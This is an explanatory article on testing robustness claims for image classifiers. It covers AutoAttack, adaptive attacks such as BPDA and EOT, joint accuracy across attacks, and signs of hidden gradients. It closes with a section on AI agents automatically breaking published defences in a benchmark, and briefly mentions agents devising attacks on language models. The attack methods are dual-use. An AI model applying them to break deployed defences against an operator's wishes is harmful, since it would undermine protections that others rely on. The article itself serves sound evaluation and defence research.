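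PMA's speed let Xie and colleagues run a much larger test, in which they attacked five of the most robust ImageNet networks on a million images selected from a collection of captioned pictures. The images had no ImageNet labels, so they measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the network's original answer. Relative robustness fell from more than 59% on the ImageNet test images to less than 19% on the new ones. The choice of attack also mattered more on the new images, where PMA gave relative robustness 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points lower than PGD on cross-entropy did.

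They estimated that running AutoAttack on all the images would take months, so they ran it on a random 10,000. It was at most 0.8 points stronger than PMA, so the fall from 59% to 19% reflects the new images more than the attack. Many of those images may show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a network's prediction for such an image is often a guess with a narrow margin. Changing a guess is less serious than changing a correct prediction, but the result shows that wide margins on ImageNet test images don't extend to photographs in general.

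### Margin methods that lost little

TRADES lost 3.35 points under AutoAttack, about as much as ordinary adversarial training did, and was not among the six defences that Ma and colleagues found vulnerable to imbalanced gradients. TRADES doesn't estimate distances or weight images by them, so it avoids two of the ways GAIRAT and MMA can go wrong.

MMA itself lost little accuracy in other settings. Its accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%, the smallest drop among the five l2 networks that Croce and Hein retested. They found that the choice of loss makes little difference on l2 networks, so the original PGD evaluations of those networks were probably more accurate. On MNIST, at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, MMA fell from 92.59% to 91.40% but kept its lead over adversarial training, which fell from 89.62% to 88.50%.

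Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack when they first published DyART, so its reported accuracy never depended on a weaker attack. DyART also held up in Brooks and colleagues' tests, where the simpler large-margin loss collapsed. One likely reason is that DyART updates the network at the boundary point, where the logit margin is zero. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves that margin at zero, so training can't improve DyART's objective just by making the scores larger, as it can with the simpler loss.

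A robustness certificate limits how far a stronger attack can lower a network's measured accuracy. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest an MNIST network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained for provable guarantees, and its accuracy under attack fell from the published 96.38% to 93.96%. Because its accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32% under any attack within the same perturbation budget, a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points.

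## How should a claim of robustness to several attack families be tested?

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but supporting the claim means ruling out every attack within the stated limits. Nobody can run them all, so a good test is designed to expose common evaluation mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists many of these mistakes, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) adds detailed case studies.

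"Several attack families" can mean several kinds of access or several perturbation types. An attacker who has the parameters can also send queries and train surrogates, so white-box robustness implies robustness to the other kinds of access. In practice, white-box searches miss some adversarial examples that query and transfer attacks find, so evaluators need to run those attacks too. These attacks are also the main test for a defence that relies on secret parameters. Robustness to one perturbation type does not imply robustness to the others, so each type needs its own attacks.

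### Say what the attacker may do

The claim should state the attacker's access, the perturbation types, a budget for each type and any limit on queries. Without these details, no experiment could contradict it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an l-infinity distance of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access.

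Any limit on the attacker needs a justification. A limit of 10,000 queries makes sense if the operator enforces it, but a limit on the attacker's computation usually doesn't. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attacker spend ten seconds instead of one to find each adversarial example doesn't make a defence more robust.

The evaluator should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the operator can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Fresh random noise meets both conditions. BARZ's fixed patterns meet the first condition less well, because replacing them means retraining.

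### Search with gradients

For white-box access, the usual starting point is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimal test for any new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD uses the same search with a loss that aims at one wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
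3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary with each of those nine classes.
4. Square Attack uses only the scores, with 5,000 queries.

APGD sets its step size automatically, which removes a common source of error. PGD keeps jumping over good points if its steps are too large, and never gets far from its start if they are too small. APGD begins with steps of twice the budget. In a 100-step run, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last review and the step size was not cut at that review. After each cut, the search returns to the best point so far.

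Targeted APGD adapts the DLR loss to a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z₍₄₎ is the fourth-highest score. Like the original DLR, this loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

The four attacks fail on different networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of about 8/255. One is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Another uses k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change in the image makes the network's internal signals jump. The other two come from Chan and colleagues and from Wang and Zhang.

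| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| k-WTA | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |

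Square was the strongest of the four attacks on the k-WTA network, where FAB changed none of the correct answers, but it was the weakest on Chan and colleagues' network. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. But its settings are fixed, and on ImageNet it targets only 9 of the 999 wrong classes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't improve the attack, and suggest starting from at least ten random points. White-box attacks at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although some have needed a million.

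### Write an attack for the particular defence

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every new defence, so the evaluator also needs an adaptive attack, designed for the defence being tested. Developers often design these attacks badly. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented all 13 using only known techniques. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

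Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each defence's paper and code to guess which part was stopping existing attacks. They then chose a loss they could increase with gradient steps, ran the attack, and revised it based on the result. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried.

**Steps with no gradient.** Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Both 118 and 119 become 112, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker with a budget of 8 can still raise 118 to 126, which rounds to 128, so the network's input changes by 16. Athalye and colleagues get around the zero gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged to get its output but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Since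 rounding changes a value only slightly, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. BPDA lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

**Randomness.** If the defence makes random choices, a gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. The attacker can average over n independent draws r₁, …, r_n, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

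∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_{r_i}(x)

One defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers said that an attack covering all the random patterns would be computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with EOT, which needs only a sample of the patterns. For random defences, Croce and Hein use a modified AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at every APGD step and 20 scores for every decision in Square. They drop FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a new random draw can undo them. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of their nine tests.

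The evaluator must also define success against a defence whose answers to the same image vary. If the defence mislabels an altered image 70% of the time, a rule that requires ten wrong answers in a row counts the attack as successful in only 2.8% of attempts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise first attacking the defence with its random choices fixed. If that fails too, the attack is probably faulty.

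Raising an attack's loss should bring the attacker closer to a real success. Raising cross-entropy doesn't do this against PadNet's "none of the above" class, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AutoAttack. Some defences add dummy classes that are easier to reach than any real wrong class, and an attack that ends in one does the defender no harm. The paper argues that AutoAttack therefore seriously overestimates the robustness of such defences.

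Developers often combine a new defence with adversarial training, which can hide that the new part does nothing or does harm. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. A network that combined this encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' attack but only 30% under BPDA. Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training alone, had 47% in the same study. The developers of thermometer encoding had trained their network on adversarial examples from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. The evaluator should therefore compare the combined defence with adversarial training alone, using the strongest attack found for each.

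New attacks need testing too, because a faulty attack makes any defence look strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a two-class classifier from the original network's features so that adversarial examples are known to exist, then checking whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

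### Send queries and plot the results

Query attacks should include both score-based and decision-based methods, since altering the scores stops only score-based attacks. One attack of each kind may not be enough, because RayS and HopSkipJump both use only labels but had opposite results against Mahmood and colleagues' threshold network.

The test should report accuracy against the number of queries as a curve, because some defences only slow the attacker down. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' noisy networks looked far more robust after 1,000 Square Attack queries than after 10,000 with averaging. Repeated queries must count towards the total, since the operator has to answer each one.

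The curve of accuracy against queries should extend well past the query limit in the claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that black-box attacks often take more than 100,000 queries. If accuracy is still falling where the curve ends, the evaluator has shown that the defense delays the attack, but can't tell where the decline will stop. For attacks without a fixed perturbation budget, such as HopSkipJump, the equivalent curve shows the median distance to the adversarial example.

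When attacks are slow, researchers are tempted to test few images. For an accuracy near 50%, testing 1,000 images instead of 100 cuts the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

### Transfer from surrogates that resemble the target

A transfer attack can make a defence look strong just because the surrogate was a poor match. Robust surrogates, for example, do better against robust targets and worse against ordinary ones, as Djilani and colleagues found. The evaluator should therefore try several:

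- the same architecture trained on the same data without the defence;
- an adversarially trained network, and preferably one trained in the same way as the target;
- a network trained on the target's own answers, as in Mahmood and colleagues' mixed attack;
- a group of different networks attacked together.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also recommend using examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence, since examples that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary often don't fool another model.

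*Defense That Attacks* uses 36 trained networks to study how adversarial training affects the transfer of attacks. It argues that evaluators should also measure how well attacks computed on a defended model work on other models. A published robust network might resist attacks itself and still be a good surrogate for attacking someone else's network.

### Report clean accuracy and refusals separately

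Clean accuracy belongs next to every robust accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer can't be fooled into changing it. If the classifier can refuse inputs, two percentages are no longer enough. Suppose an evaluator tests one on 100 images and runs two attacks, one that tries to cause wrong labels and one that tries to cause refusals:

| Test | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
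| No attack | 76 | 18 | 6 |
| Attack aimed at wrong labels | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Attack aimed at refusals | 5 | 89 | 6 |

Under the attack that tries to cause wrong labels, robust accuracy is 20% if a refusal counts as an error and 85% if it counts as a success for the defence. Only the 20% figure can be compared with the robust accuracy of a network that can't refuse. The attack that tries to cause refusals hardly matters if a person checks the refused images, but it would disable a system that depends on automatic answers. A combined score such as Mahmood and colleagues' δ can't distinguish these cases.

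Most classifiers of this kind refuse an image when a score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more ordinary images, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask for a ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks refused against the share of ordinary images refused as the threshold varies.

### Score each image by its worst attack

An operator can't choose which attack comes, so an image should count as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly. White-box attacks break images 1 to 4, query attacks break images 3 to 6, and a transfer attack breaks image 7. Accuracy is 60% under white-box attacks, 60% under query attacks and 90% under transfer. Only images 8, 9 and 10 survive all three kinds of attack, so joint accuracy is 30%.

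Let c(x, a) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

joint accuracy = mean over x of [ min over a of c(x, a) ]

A common mistake is to reverse the order by averaging over the images for each attack and then reporting the lowest average. In the example, that gives 60%, twice the correct figure. Averaging the three accuracies is worse still, giving 70%. Adding a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise that average to 77.5%, while joint accuracy would stay at 30%.

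Readers can't calculate the joint accuracy from the separate ones, so the evaluator has to record the result for each image under each attack. If accuracy is 60%, 60% and 90% under three attacks, the joint accuracy could be anywhere from 10%, if no two attacks broke the same image, to 60%, if one of the two stronger attacks broke every image that the others did.

The same calculation can include different perturbation types. If an l1 attack breaks images 2 and 8, accuracy under l1 is 80%, but joint accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. Joint accuracy extends the union accuracy that researchers use for several norms to several kinds of attacker access. Each added attack can lower joint accuracy but not raise it, so two defences are comparable only if both face an equally thorough set of attacks, including an adaptive attack designed for each defence.

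### Warning signs

Some results are impossible unless an attack has failed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Query or transfer attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
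- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The k-WTA network showed the sign too, since Square beat all three gradient attacks. The sign also appears in milder form on networks that are largely robust. On eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including Mądry and colleagues' network, Square found more adversarial examples than any of the gradient attacks. The sign shows that the gradient search missed adversarial examples, but not how many.

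In the ten-image example, this problem is visible only in the results for each image, because white-box and query attacks both leave 60% overall accuracy. Query attacks broke images 5 and 6 and the transfer attack broke image 7, but the white-box attacks missed all three. A white-box attacker could have used the same altered images, so true white-box accuracy is at most 30%. The evaluator should find out why the gradients failed on those three images, perhaps by trying another loss or starting the search from the adversarial examples already found. Images 8 to 10 could also have survived because of the same fault.

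Another test is to attack with a very large budget. Suppose the ten images come from ten different classes, and images 8, 9 and 10 still survive at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives the grey image one label, which can be correct for at most one of the ten images, so the attacks missed an adversarial example for at least two of the three survivors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero, which makes this kind of failure easy to see.

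A defence can pass all five checks and still be weak, as Ma and colleagues found with imbalanced gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof, especially for defences that add random noise, and conclude that it isn't a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case.

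### Do published defences survive a retest?

Most of the defences that independent researchers have retested did much worse than claimed. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at a 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that all 13 defences they retested did worse than claimed, but their sample is less representative because they chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out near-duplicates.

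More recent retests have had similar results. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found only very small robustness in a network whose gradients look meaningful to people, and blames the developers' evaluation methods for the original claim of robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) lists adversarial training among the defences that have withstood adaptive attacks, but adds that its protection doesn't carry over from one type of threat to another. Retests also remain rare. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-evaluated earlier defences.

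### Automating the attacker

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates part of the design of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded can't be automated. It breaks published adaptive attacks into reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. The search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and was about as strong or stronger on the other 14.

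Language models can also write the attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial versions within a fixed budget. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tests the gradient with one FGSM step, and then runs a full iterative attack.

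Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on published defences in the first version of the study, got 31 of the 51 to run and made 22 differentiable. It got an FGSM attack working on 13 and an iterative attack working on 11. Old software caused many of the failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, a programming library. When a defence hid its gradients but still allowed gradient steps, the agent never found the right fix.

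Newer models break more published defences. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two were almost equal on the teaching examples (79% and 75%). An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the teaching examples. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents can probably break more.

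The benchmark counts an attack as successful if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy, but this is a poor test of a particular claim. By that rule, the MMA network in Croce and Hein's tests counts as broken because its robust accuracy of 41.44% is just under half its clean accuracy of 84.36%. Mądry and colleagues' network, with 44.04% and 87.14%, does not, though the two were about equally far from collapse. The rule also wouldn't count a defence as broken if it claimed 75% robust accuracy but had only 50%, with clean accuracy of 90%. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a success in the benchmark isn't a definitive break, since they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings for them.

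In the related field of attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones.

An agent is most useful as an early step in a test, before a person writes an adaptive attack. In the first version of the study, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could run many before publishing. Anyone can check the adversarial examples an agent finds by running the classifier on them. Finding none doesn't show that the defence is robust, since the agent may have failed only because of an outdated software library.
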